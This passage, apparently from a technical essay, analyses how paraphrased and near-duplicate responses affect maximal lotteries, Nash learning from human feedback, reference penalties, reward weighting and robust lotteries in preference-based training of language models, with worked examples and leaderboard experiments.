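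If the wordings of each answer form an exact component, the same argument gives a tighter bound for answers. A new response can introduce an answer that beats the lottery over answers only if that answer is not already in the sample. The chance of this is at most 1/(n + 1) times the expected number of answers that appear exactly once and have positive probability.

In the agenda with ten wordings of *b* and one each of *a* and *c*, two answers (*a* and *c*) meet this description, so the estimate is 2/12, or 17%. Removing the responses one at a time confirms the count. Without *a*, the lottery always selects *b*, which *a* beats, and without *c*, it always selects *a*, which *c* beats. Removing any one wording of *b* leaves the lottery over answers unchanged.

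### What the sample leaves out

The bound compares the lottery only with new draws from the same generator, not with the best text that a person, another model or the same model with a different prompt could write. It no longer applies once training changes the model. It also fails if the developer asks for each response to differ from the earlier ones, because the draws are no longer independent.

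A lottery that is unlikely to be beaten can still lose by a large margin. Suppose the generator gives one answer once in 1,000 draws, and every annotator prefers it to all the others. A sample of 30 misses it 97% of the time, and the developer would need about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it. When the sample of 30 misses this answer, the lottery on that sample loses to it by a margin of 1, but the bound can be low because the next draw is unlikely to be that answer.

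Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, avoid this problem by defining their guarantee relative to the generator. They look for a statement that no group of voters can block. A group that makes up a share t of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer a set of other statements that makes up more than 1 - t + ε of the generator's output, where ε is a small tolerance. Statements that no group can block make up at least a share ε of the output, so they can't be arbitrarily rare. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², and the paper proves that no algorithm can always succeed with fewer. Maximal lotteries don't guarantee this, because a Condorcet winner can be arbitrarily rare in the generator's output.

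The drawback of Chooi and colleagues' criterion is that the number of copies matters by design. In their example, a model writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. If voters regard the neutral summaries as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, a clone-proof rule such as Schulze's selects the insult, and so does a maximal lottery. Under their criterion with ε near zero, any group of more than about 1% of voters can block the insult if its members all prefer the neutral summaries. But this protection depends on how often the model writes insults. If it wrote them half the time, the group would need to include about half the voters. The criterion therefore requires a distribution that voters broadly accept, whereas for a maximal lottery an answer's frequency matters only because it affects whether the sample contains that answer.

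## How paraphrases affect a language model trained towards a maximal lottery

A developer can train a language model to give responses with the probabilities of a maximal lottery, instead of computing a lottery over sampled responses. In principle, the trained model then inherits the lottery's guarantees about copies. But developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, normally the version they started training from. This penalty makes an answer's probability depend partly on how often the reference model gives it.

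### The training target

Machine learning researchers call a model's probability distribution over responses its policy. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, begin by training a preference model, a network that reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. They then look for the policy π that solves

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

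where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a random person prefers a response from π to one from π′. As Halpern and colleagues note, for one prompt, a finite agenda and no penalty, the solution is the maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove the same for an agenda of all texts up to a maximum length.

The equivalence holds only if indifference counts as half a win for each side. This matters for paraphrases because annotators are often indifferent between them. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer *a* to *b*, and a developer counts only strict preferences, so that a response scores zero against itself. The policy with the best worst-case score then produces *a* only 40% of the time, because mixing makes it harder for the opponent to force a tie. Munos and colleagues avoid this by requiring the two win rates in any pair to sum to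 one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that forcing annotators to choose also gives the right target if indifferent annotators choose at random, and they recommend randomising the order of the responses to limit position bias.

### One training step

Finding an equilibrium normally means training two policies against each other, which is unstable and requires memory for both. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one policy playing against itself is enough, because the game is symmetric. They call the method self-play preference optimization. For a language model, *REBEL* (2024) describes the practical version, which comes down to this:

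1. Draw a prompt and sample at least two responses from the current policy.
2. Ask the preference model to compare them, and use each response's win rate against the others as its reward.
3. Adjust the network to make responses with high win rates more likely and those with low win rates less likely.
4. Repeat with the new policy, whose responses are now the opponents.

In the idealised version of step 3, the new probability of a response y is proportional to

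π(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π)),

where η sets the step size. If the policy gives *a* and *b* half the probability each, *a* wins 55% of comparisons with the policy's own responses and *b* wins 45%. With η = 1, the step raises *a* from 50% to 52.5%. The gap between the win rates stays at 0.1 however the policy mixes the two, so *a* passes 99% after 46 steps.

If *b* has nine phrasings that tie with one another and do equally well against *a*, all nine receive the same reward at every step, so their total probability changes as if *b* were a single response. But if training starts with equal probability on all ten texts, *a* starts at 10% and needs 22 steps to overtake *b*. Without a penalty, the number of phrasings affects how long training takes but not its final result.

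When majorities form a cycle, the policy may keep circling the equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee therefore covers the average of all the policies from the training run, not the last one. A developer who saves only the last policy may get quite different probabilities. Swamy and colleagues' practical algorithm returns the single policy that does best on validation data, and the guarantee doesn't cover that policy either.

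Self-play preference optimization (SPPO), another method with almost the same name, follows the same idealised step. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes how SPPO samples several responses, estimates their win rates and fits the change in each response's log probability to a target. That target should be η(win rate − ½), but the survey's formula squares the term in parentheses, which would treat a heavy loss like a heavy win, so anyone implementing the method should check the original paper.

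Munos and colleagues tested several choices of training opponent on a summarisation task, with a large language model as the judge. A policy trained only to beat the starting model won 94% of comparisons with it, but 15% with a policy trained on a conventional reward model. A policy trained by pure self-play won 49% against that reward-based policy, and the best version, trained against a mixture of itself and the starting model, won 60%. They caution that the comparison was not designed to show that one approach is better, since the results also depend on the quality of the preference and reward models. They did not test what happens when an answer has many phrasings.

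### An experiment with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether training a language model by self-play reaches the maximal lottery. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, for its favourite colour and generated 2,048 artificial comparisons from populations with known rankings. They trained one copy by self-play and another with a conventional reward model.

| Population | Self-play | Reward model |
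|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | blue, near 100% | red, near 100% |
| The same five without green | blue, near 100% | blue, near 100% |
| Three rankings that form a balanced cycle | about 33% each | green, 100% |

The paper presents the first two rows as a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives, but they also test cloning consistency, because every voter ranks green directly below red and the two colours therefore form an exact component. Adding green reversed the reward-trained model's choice but didn't affect the model trained by self-play. The reward-trained model's choice changed for the same reason that adding a copy can change a Borda winner.

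This is good evidence that the method works when the component is exact and the agenda is tiny. The experiment removed most of the difficulties of open-ended text. Each answer was a single word, and each run used only one prompt. Maura-Rivero and colleagues set the penalty to zero and took the win rates directly from the dataset instead of training a preference model. They also drew 10% of each training batch uniformly from the three colours so that the model kept trying all of them, which isn't possible when the options are all useful pieces of advice.

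### What the reference penalty does

Munos and colleagues penalise a policy π by τ times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy μ. The divergence is the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as π favours responses that μ rarely gives. One reason for the penalty is that the preference model may be more accurate on responses like those μ produces.

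Some methods add a penalty for distance from the current policy, which makes each step smaller, to the penalty for distance from the reference policy, which changes the target. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies self-play to image generators, uses both penalties and explains that always taking the best response to the current policy can be unstable.

Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. At that equilibrium, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so the quantity

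P(y ≻ π) - τ · log(π(y)/μ(y))

must be the same for every response y that the reference policy can produce. Solving for π(y) shows that

π(y) is proportional to μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

The win rate here runs from 0 to 1 and measures y against the equilibrium policy itself. Swamy and colleagues use margins from -1 to 1, so putting their margins into the formula without halving them has the same effect as halving the penalty.

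In the example where 60% prefer *a*, the win rate of *a* is always 0.1 higher than *b*'s. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the penalty game therefore multiplies the reference odds of *a* by exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7. If the reference model gives both answers the same total probability, *a* receives 73%. Dividing the reference probability of *b* equally among nine tied phrasings leaves *a* at 73%, because each phrasing gets a ninth of what *b* had.

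But if all ten texts have the same reference probability, *b* starts with nine times the probability of *a*, and *a* ends up with only 23%. The table shows the probability of *a* in both cases for different penalties.

| Penalty strength τ | Equal reference probability per answer | Equal reference probability per text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 94% |
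| none | 100% | 100% |

Tied phrasings are therefore harmless if they divide their answer's reference probability among themselves, but not if each extra phrasing gives the answer more. Suppose all texts have equal reference probability, and the losing answer has k phrasings while the winner has one. The winner then keeps more than half the probability only if τ is below (p − 0.5)/log k, where p is the size of its majority as a fraction. With nine phrasings, the limit is 0.046 for a 60% majority and 0.0046 for a 51% majority.

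Stopping early has the same effect as the penalty in this example. Ten steps of unpenalised training with η = 1 also multiply the initial odds by 2.7, giving 73% or 23%. Setting the penalty to zero therefore doesn't remove the starting model's influence if training is short.

Which case applies depends on how the reference model learned its probabilities. A language model doesn't give every possible text equal weight, so an answer doesn't automatically gain by having many phrasings. But suppose a developer first fine-tunes the model on ten example responses, nine of which are different phrasings of *b*. A model that reproduces those frequencies gives *b* a total probability of 90%, and the penalty preserves much of that advantage.

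Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare random dictatorship to a model trained only to predict text, with writers as the voters and each writer's influence proportional to the amount of text they contributed. On this view, the penalty pulls the policy towards a vote that counts each repetition of an opinion as another vote. The comparison is loose because people also write opinions they don't hold, but it explains why a reference model's frequencies are a poor substitute for annotators' preferences.

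### When annotators prefer one phrasing

Tied phrasings are harmless because training doesn't change how the policy divides an answer's probability among them. When annotators prefer some phrasings to others, the policy shifts probability towards the preferred ones, and the penalty for this shift lowers the answer's total probability. The formula below gives the size of this effect. It is an original derivation from the equilibrium condition, not a published result.

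For a cluster C, let D be the KL divergence between the policy's division of probability within the cluster and the reference model's. Averaging the equilibrium condition over the policy's own responses in C shows that the cluster's total probability is proportional to

μ(C) · exp(-D) · exp(P(C ≻ π)/τ),

where P(C ≻ π) is the average win rate of those responses. The formula holds for any grouping, whether or not the clusters are exact components.

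Suppose *a* has two phrasings that share its reference probability equally, and each beats *b* with 60% of the vote. If the two phrasings tie with each other, *a* receives 73% at a penalty strength of 0.1. If every annotator prefers the first phrasing to the second, the policy gives the first about 96% of the answer's probability. D is then about 0.51, which reduces the answer's reference weight by 40%, and *a* receives only 62%, even though no annotator's preference between *a* and *b* has changed.

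If an answer has k equally likely phrasings, the factor exp(-D) is at least 1/k. It equals 1/k when the policy uses only one phrasing, because then only that phrasing's reference probability counts. Extra phrasings can therefore help an answer by raising its reference probability, or hurt it by dividing that probability among texts that annotators dislike.

### Which axioms survive the penalty

Condorcet consistency fails, since *a* should have received 100%. Every response that the reference model can produce keeps some probability, however badly it loses. A good answer can also remain rare. Suppose the reference model gives an answer once in 1,000 responses, every annotator prefers it to each of the others, and the others tie with one another. The policy with τ = 0.1 then gives that answer only 13%. If only 60% of annotators prefer it to each of the others, it receives 0.3%.

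Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that a single text is unlikely to beat every other possible text. They argue that it is enough for the output to stay in the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside the group. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, this might be a collection of good summaries. A maximal lottery always stays inside the Smith set. If it gave some probability to responses outside the set, it would lose to the lottery that drops those responses and rescales the rest, or to any member of the set if it gave the set no probability. The penalised policy doesn't always stay inside, since in the running example it gives 27% to *b* although the Smith set contains only *a*.

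Population consistency still holds if both groups use the same reference model and penalty. If one policy satisfies the equilibrium condition for each group's preferences, it also satisfies the condition for the merged group, as averaging the two conditions shows. Because the equilibrium is unique, the strong version of the axiom also holds, although maximal lotteries violate it.

Cloning consistency holds only when the phrasings tie and the answer's total reference probability stays fixed. Composition consistency fails because the way probability is divided within a component depends on the reference model and on the answer's popularity. In a component C with total probability π(C), the members' shares are those of the penalised equilibrium among them alone, with a penalty of τ/π(C) instead of τ. If an answer has 20% of the probability, a penalty of 0.1 acts like a penalty of 0.5 among its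 phrasings. A 51% majority for one of two equally likely phrasings then gives that phrasing 50.5% of the answer's probability, where a maximal lottery would give it all of the answer's probability. This is arguably an improvement when the phrasings differ only trivially.

The penalty also makes the probabilities change gradually. In Delemazure's profile of 1,001 voters, where removing *a* moved all of a maximal lottery's probability to *c*, the penalised policy with τ = 0.1 keeps all three responses within about 1% of their reference proportions. If the reference probability of *a* goes to its near-duplicate *b* when *a* is removed, the probability of *c* barely changes.

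The welfare guarantee that Halpern and colleagues report also still holds. It concerns the ratio of the best policy's average reward to the chosen policy's, when annotators compare responses by the Bradley–Terry model. Among rules that use one comparison per annotator, a maximal lottery has the smallest worst-case ratio, apart from lower-order terms. Under the penalty, the guarantee compares the equilibrium only with policies that are no farther from the reference model than the equilibrium is. If the reference model heavily favours *b* because *b* has many phrasings, a policy that always gives *a* may be too far away to count.

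### When the preference model misjudges wording

The guarantees so far assume that the preference model is correct. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that Munos and colleagues' analysis assumes a known preference model, and Swamy and colleagues leave errors in learned preferences to future work. Munos and colleagues point out that a perfect preference model, unlike a reward model, would not depend on which responses the developer sampled to train it. With finite data, however, a preference model's accuracy depends on how many similar responses it was trained on.

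Errors can make the number of phrasings matter even when annotators treat them all alike. Suppose 40% of annotators prefer *b* to *a*, whatever the phrasing of *b*. The preference model estimates this share separately for each phrasing, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of five percentage points. The chance that it wrongly gives at least one phrasing of *b* a majority over *a* is:

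- 2% with one phrasing
- 19% with nine phrasings
- 90% with 100 phrasings

One such error is enough to reverse the outcome, because *a* then loses to one phrasing of *b*. If the preference model correctly scores the phrasings of *b* as tied with one another, that phrasing loses to no other response, and unpenalised training gives *b* all the probability. The maximal lottery still satisfies cloning consistency, but the phrasings are no longer clones under the preference model.

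Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a network tends to make similar mistakes on similar texts. There are then fewer separate chances for an error, but one mistake can affect a whole answer rather than a single phrasing. For example, a preference model that overrates long responses may overrate every detailed phrasing of *b*. By the earlier bound for near-duplicates, if the errors in the margins between answers are at most e, the lottery loses to any answer by at most e. However, the largest error is likely to grow as the policy explores more phrasings.

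The reference penalty limits how far one error can move the policy. A text whose win rate against the policy is overestimated by five points gets about 1.6 times its correct weight relative to other texts when τ = 0.1, but 148 times when τ = 0.01. A weaker penalty therefore removes more of the reference model's bias towards common answers, but also lets the preference model's errors distort the policy more. No penalty strength avoids both problems, so a developer needs to measure how the preference model handles paraphrases to choose one sensibly.

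Swamy and colleagues tested the effect of random errors in preferences, although in simulated control tasks rather than text. When they flipped some preferences at random, self-play did about as well as a reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. They suggest that fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise, and that a learned preference model might do the same. Averaging would not remove a systematic preference for certain wordings.

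### When one network answers every prompt

The formulas also assume that the policy can adjust the probability of every response to every prompt independently. A language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so making one response more likely can change the probabilities of others. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that a reward model with shared parameters can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers. These results don't cover policies trained by self-play, but a policy that can't adjust each probability independently can also miss a clear winner.

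Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses. The second beats the first with 90% of the vote and the third with 82%, so it is the Condorcet winner. The third beats the first with 67%. If the policy must give the first response exactly twice the probability of the second, the best available policy always gives the third, which wins 50.5% of comparisons with a two-to-one mixture of the first and second. The same could happen if the first two responses were a garbled and a clear phrasing of one answer, and the network couldn't produce the clear one without producing the garbled one twice as often.

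Paraphrased prompts create a different problem when a network can't respond to each prompt separately. Munos and colleagues' objective averages win rates over the training prompts, so a prompt that appears more often gets more weight. This doesn't affect the target if the policy can respond to each prompt separately. But suppose a network can't distinguish two questions and must use the same policy for both. On the first question, 60% of annotators prefer *a* to *b*, and on the second, 55% prefer *b*. If each question appears once, *a* wins 52.5% on average and the network always gives *a*. If the developer adds two paraphrases of the second question, *b* wins 51.25% on average and the network always gives *b*, even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

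This is an extreme case, because real networks can usually distinguish questions to some extent. But it shows that duplicate prompts can change the result even when every response has only one phrasing. Cloning consistency does not prevent this, because it applies only to copies of responses to a fixed prompt.

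## How to limit the influence of near-duplicates and test the result

A developer who finds several versions of one answer in an agenda can merge them before the vote, or use one lottery to choose the answer and a second to choose its wording. A developer who trains on rewards can give less weight to responses that resemble many others. If the margins are uncertain, a robust lottery guards against the worst plausible case. Unless a source is named, the results below on merging, two-stage choice and testing are original derivations, not published results.

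### Merging variants before the vote

Merging pools the judgements on all versions of an answer and treats them as judgements on one alternative. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping responses into "meta-alternatives" in this way because, in practice, each generated response may appear in only one comparison. Estimating a margin to within 0.05 takes 1,540 comparisons per pair, so merging the twelve responses about the manager into three answers reduces the total from more than 100,000 comparisons to 4,620.

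The margin of a merged answer is the average of its wordings' margins. If the wordings form an exact component, they all have the same margin, so merging loses no information about how the answers compare. Otherwise, the average depends on which wordings the developer sampled. Suppose *b*, the advice to tell the manager now, has a tactful wording that wins 55% of the vote against *a* and a curt one that wins 35%. The merged answer wins 45%, so *a* beats it, although *a* loses to the tactful wording. With four tactful wordings and one curt one, the merged answer wins 51% and beats *a*. The winner again depends on the number of versions, which merging was supposed to prevent.

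A loose similarity threshold can do more damage. In the original cycle, *a* beats *b* by 0.2, *b* beats *c* by 0.6 and *c* beats *a* by 0.2, and *b* receives probability 1/5. If the threshold merges *a* with *c*, the merged answer loses to *b* by an average of 0.2, so *b* receives probability 1. An analyst who merges responses should therefore repeat the calculation with a stricter and a looser threshold and report all three lotteries.

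### Choosing an answer first and a wording second

Two-stage choice also needs clusters, but it keeps the wordings separate:

1. Enter one margin for each pair of clusters, such as the average over their wordings, and compute a maximal lottery over the clusters.
2. Compute a maximal lottery over the wordings inside each cluster.
3. Draw a cluster from the first lottery and a wording from that cluster's lottery.

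If the clusters are exact components, composition consistency guarantees that the two-stage lottery gives the same result as a single lottery over all the texts. For near-duplicates the results can differ, but the two-stage lottery loses to no text by more than e if every margin between texts from two different clusters is within e of the margin entered for those clusters. Let z be any text in a cluster D. The lottery over clusters does not lose to D under the entered margins, and using the true margins instead worsens its result against z by at most e. The wordings inside D do not lose to z on average, because the second lottery is maximal.

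The method prevents some of the extreme changes that near-duplicates can cause. In the earlier example with 200 annotators, *b* beat *c* by two votes and its more popular variant *b′* lost to *c* by two, and a single lottery gave *c* a probability of about 96%. With two stages, the average margin between the cluster and *c* is zero, so breaking the tie evenly gives the cluster and *c* half the probability each. No text beats this lottery by more than 0.005.

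Averaging reduces the effect of narrow majorities but does not remove it. In the cycle where every margin was 0.02, adding a version of *a* that improved on the original by 0.01 cut the probability of *b* from 1/3 to 1/6. With two stages, it falls only to 1/4.

The developer can also choose one wording from each cluster first and then compare only those. If annotators prefer the tactful version of *b*, that version represents the answer and beats *a*, however many curt versions the agenda contains. But the wording that wins inside a cluster may do worse outside it. Among the 200 annotators, *b′* would represent the advice and lose to *c*, which would receive probability 1. Averaging is safer when wordings differ trivially, but choosing one wording is better when it clearly does best against every rival answer.

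### Weighting responses by how isolated they are

Procaccia and colleagues avoid sorting responses into clusters. Their method applies to the rewards a developer fits to comparisons, not to lottery probabilities. They call a reward-learning method robust to approximate clones if adding a response within a small enough distance ε of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than δ and gives the two near-duplicates rewards within δ of each other. This must hold for every set of responses and every tolerance δ, and ε may depend on both. The definition assumes enough data for the observed win rates to equal the true ones.

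Standard reward learning fails this test even when the new response is an exact copy. In the proof, 40% of annotators tend to rank three alternatives x, y, z, another 30% tend to rank them z, x, y, and the other 30% y, z, x. They choose with Bradley–Terry noise, which produces these win rates:

| | Against x | Against y | Against z | Total | Total with a copy of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
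| y | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| z | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The fitted rewards rank the responses by their totals, so adding a copy of z moves y ahead of x. The maximal lottery for the same win rates gives about 42% to x, 15% to y and 42% to z, and adding the copy only splits z's share between z and its copy.

Pooling the data of exact copies solves the problem for them, but Procaccia and colleagues state that such preprocessing cannot make standard reward learning robust to near-duplicates, because the definition must hold for every tolerance, however small. They instead give each response x a weight w(x). To find it, they place all the responses in a reference space, usually a region of an embedding, and measure the share of that space that lies closer to x than to any other sampled response. The weighted method chooses the rewards r that minimise

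−Σₓ Σᵧ w(x) · w(y) · P(x ≻ y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) · Σₓ w(x) · r(x)²

Here P(x ≻ y) is the share of verdicts for x over y, and σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. The second sum keeps the rewards from growing without limit, and λ sets its strength. The fitted rewards now order the responses by weighted average win rate. In the example, if x, y and z start with equal weights, z and its copy each get half of z's weight, and x stays first.

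Their illustration places responses at three corners of a unit square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-duplicate is added at (0.9,1), it gets a weight of about 0.395, and the weight of the response at (1,1) falls to 0.025. Together they have a weight of 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the original response alone, so a near-duplicate still adds some influence, but much less than a second full vote. The added weight shrinks to zero as the two points move together.

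Under the earlier assumptions of Bradley–Terry choice and gradually changing rewards, any fitted reward changes by at most an amount proportional to the square root of the distance between the near-duplicates. Stable rewards may still be inaccurate. Procaccia and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover a population's average rewards from comparisons. They construct two populations in which one response beats another exactly a third of the time, but the gap between the two responses' average rewards can differ between the populations by any amount.

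#### The case study on Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance. It also played three types of annotator:

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
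| 30% | art | food | romance |

One dataset drew the two topics in each comparison from food, art and romance. The other added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which raised the share of descriptions about food from a third to about half. Each dataset contained 1,000 comparisons, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 training runs.

Under standard reward learning, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. Under the weighted method, the average rewards of the three topics stayed roughly the same.

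Adding up the win percentages explains the reversal. If annotators followed their interests exactly, romance would win 70% against art and 40% against food, while art would win 30% against romance and 70% against food. Romance therefore leads art by 110 points to 100. Adding restaurants, which performs like food, gives romance another 40 points and art another 70, so art leads by 170 to 150. The maximal lottery would give 2/5 to romance, 1/5 to art and 2/5 to food, and adding restaurants would only split food's 2/5 between food and restaurants.

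The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but it doesn't measure how common it is. Procaccia and colleagues point out that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might mix the topics instead of dividing so sharply between them. The annotators were also simulated, and a description of restaurants is less similar to a description of food than a paraphrase would be.

#### What the weights depend on

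The weights depend on the embedding, the measure of distance and the reference space, so Halpern and colleagues say that the method requires users to specify when responses count as close instead of detecting duplicates. If the embedding places a response with the true date of a treaty very close to one with a false date, the method treats them as near-duplicates.

The main experiment used the unit cube in the embedding space as its reference space, although Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that the cube may include many points that are not reasonable answers. They repeated the experiment with a space closer to the observed responses, and romance kept the highest reward in both datasets. This is only weak evidence that the choice of space rarely matters, because they tested two spaces on one prompt.

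An analyst should not apply these weights to a margin matrix. If p is a maximal lottery, multiplying every M(x,y) by w(x) · w(y) gives a new maximal lottery proportional to p(x)/w(x). A low weight raises a response's probability because it shrinks the margins by which the response loses. Suppose *a* and *c* each have weight 1/3, and ten tied wordings of *b* share the remaining third equally. Weighting the margins would raise the wordings' total probability from 20% to 71%.

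### Robust lotteries

A robust lottery does not try to identify duplicates. Khalaf and colleagues start with a set of plausible margin matrices, such as one for each possible mix of annotator groups. They choose the lottery p that solves

maximise over p the minimum, over matrices M in the set and responses y, of M(p,y).

This is an ordinary maximal lottery when the set contains only one matrix. With several matrices, the best guaranteed margin may be negative, because every lottery might lose in at least one of them.

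For groups, the set depends on a number ρ between 0 and 1, the largest share of the total weight that may move between groups. At ρ = 0, the method uses only the observed mix, and at ρ = 1 it protects against every possible mix. The ρ = 1 case needs only a small change to the original linear program, which now has one constraint for each response in each group and maximises the smallest margin v, which may now be negative.

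The earlier example with English and Spanish speakers shows the difference. The two groups disagree only about models 1 and 3. English speakers prefer model 1, and Spanish speakers prefer model 3. The last two columns give each lottery's win rate against its strongest opponent in that group.

| Lottery | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal, 51% English | 100% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 20% |
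| Maximal, 49% English | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | 35% | 35% |
| Robust, any mix | 67% | 33% | 0 | 40% | 40% |

The robust lottery doesn't change when the English share crosses 50%, and it raises the lowest win rate from 20% or 35% to 40%. But it gives a third of the probability to model 2, even though 80% of each group prefers model 1. Model 2 gets this probability because it beats model 3, model 1's strongest opponent among Spanish speakers.

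#### Which variants cannot change the result

The earlier theorem of Khalaf and colleagues on weaker variants applies only if the variant does no better than the original against any opponent, in any matrix in the set. Moving the variant's probability to the original then never lowers the lottery's margins, and the result is a robust lottery for the agenda without the variant. The condition is easy to check by comparing the variant's row with the original's in each group's matrix, entry by entry. It fails if the variant is even slightly better against one opponent in one group, so it suits an outdated version of a model better than a paraphrase.

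Treating the margins as uncertain also does not stop a better variant from shifting probability. When the improved version replaces *a* in the same narrow cycle, the ordinary lottery gives *b* 17%, down from 33%. A robust lottery whose uncertainty set contains every matrix with entries within 0.01 of the estimates gives *b* 15%. Robust lotteries protect the worst-case margin, but their probabilities can be just as sensitive.

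Robust lotteries also violate population consistency. Khalaf and colleagues construct two sets of matrices for which the same lottery, an even split between two alternatives, is robust. When the sets are merged in equal parts, a lottery with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 gives a better guarantee. The best guarantee after merging is at least the weighted average of the two earlier ones, but a developer can no longer cite the theorem that singles out maximal lotteries.

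#### Experiments on model leaderboards

Khalaf and colleagues tested robust lotteries on leaderboards, where the alternatives are models rather than texts. They took 37,109 votes on 23 models from LMArena, cast between April and July 2025, and grouped them by whether the prompt was in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. About 70% of the votes were on English prompts.

The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fully robust lottery mixed it with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back from the calculation, raising ρ improved the win rate in the worst-served groups and slightly lowered it in the best-served ones. The gap between win rates on the votes used in the calculation and on those held back fell from about six percentage points to two. The trade-off was similar on votes from HUMAINE, a dataset that records annotators' ethnic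 group and political affiliation.

Some of the differences between groups are based on very few votes. For Gemini 2.0 Flash against Opus 4, one of the pairs with the most disagreement, there were 54 comparisons in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. A majority among five votes can easily reverse by chance, so part of the protection may be against noise.

Khalaf and colleagues also give a formula for the ρ needed to cover sampling error in the group shares. With four groups and 37,109 votes, ρ is about 0.02 at 95% confidence. Choosing a much larger ρ therefore means deciding how far future users may differ from past voters. None of these experiments added paraphrases or tested whether similar responses changed the lottery.

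### A test with added paraphrases

An analyst can measure the effect of near-duplicates directly:

1. Compute the maximal lottery over the original agenda.
2. Add an exact copy of each response, with the same margins and a tie against the original. If the total probability of any answer changes, correct the program or its tie-breaking before going on.
3. Write several paraphrases of every answer, including answers with zero probability, because a slightly better version of a losing answer can win.
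4. Have annotators from the same groups, in the same proportions, compare each paraphrase with the original wording of every other answer and with the other versions of its own answer.
5. Add the paraphrases of one answer, recompute the lottery and total the probabilities by cluster. Remove them and repeat for the next answer.
6. For each run, report the largest change in any cluster's probability. Beside it, report the largest expected loss to any cluster, applying the new totals to the original margins.
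7. Resample the annotators, for example 200 times, and recompute the original lottery each time. If resampling alone produces changes of the same size, the data cannot show that the paraphrases matter.

If you add one answer's paraphrases at a time, nobody has to compare paraphrases of different answers. With three answers and three paraphrases of each, the test requires 36 new comparisons, half of them between versions of the same answer.

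The table shows four possible results for the question about the manager. In the second and fourth rows, annotators also prefer the new wording to the original.

| New wording | *a* | *b* | *c* | Largest change | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Version of *a* that does 0.04 better against *b* and *c* | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.024 |
| Version of *b* that does worse against every response | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
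| Version of *b* that beats *a* by 0.10 instead of losing by 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The two measures capture different things. In the second row, the new lottery still wins 48.8% of comparisons with its strongest opponent, so the paraphrase hardly matters by either measure. In the fourth row, the new lottery would win only 40% against *a* if *b* still had its original wording, so the new text is not a near-duplicate in any sense that matters to annotators. In the narrow cycle, by contrast, the probabilities changed a lot with almost no loss.

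### Which remedy fits which result

- If both numbers are small, two-stage choice with average margins is enough. Merging is a reasonable shortcut when judgements are scarce.
- If the change is large but the loss is small, the answers are nearly tied. Two-stage choice may reduce the change, but the developer should report the range of probabilities across the runs instead of a single figure.
- If the loss is large, the wordings belong in separate clusters. Merging them would hide a difference that changes which answer wins.
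- If the lottery changes when the mix of annotators changes, even without paraphrases, a robust lottery addresses the cause.
- If the developer trains on rewards, weighting is the relevant remedy, and the test should compare rewards before and after adding the paraphrases.

Merging can also erase a difference between groups that cancels out in the pooled data. Suppose that, against *a*, a formal wording of *b* wins 70% in one group of annotators and 40% in a second group of equal size, while an informal wording wins 40% in the first and 70% in the second. Each wording wins 55% overall, so their pooled margins are equal and don't show the difference. A developer who can tell the groups apart could give each its preferred wording and win 70% in both, whereas choosing a wording at random wins 55%. Before merging, an analyst should compare the margins within each group as well as in the pooled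 data.
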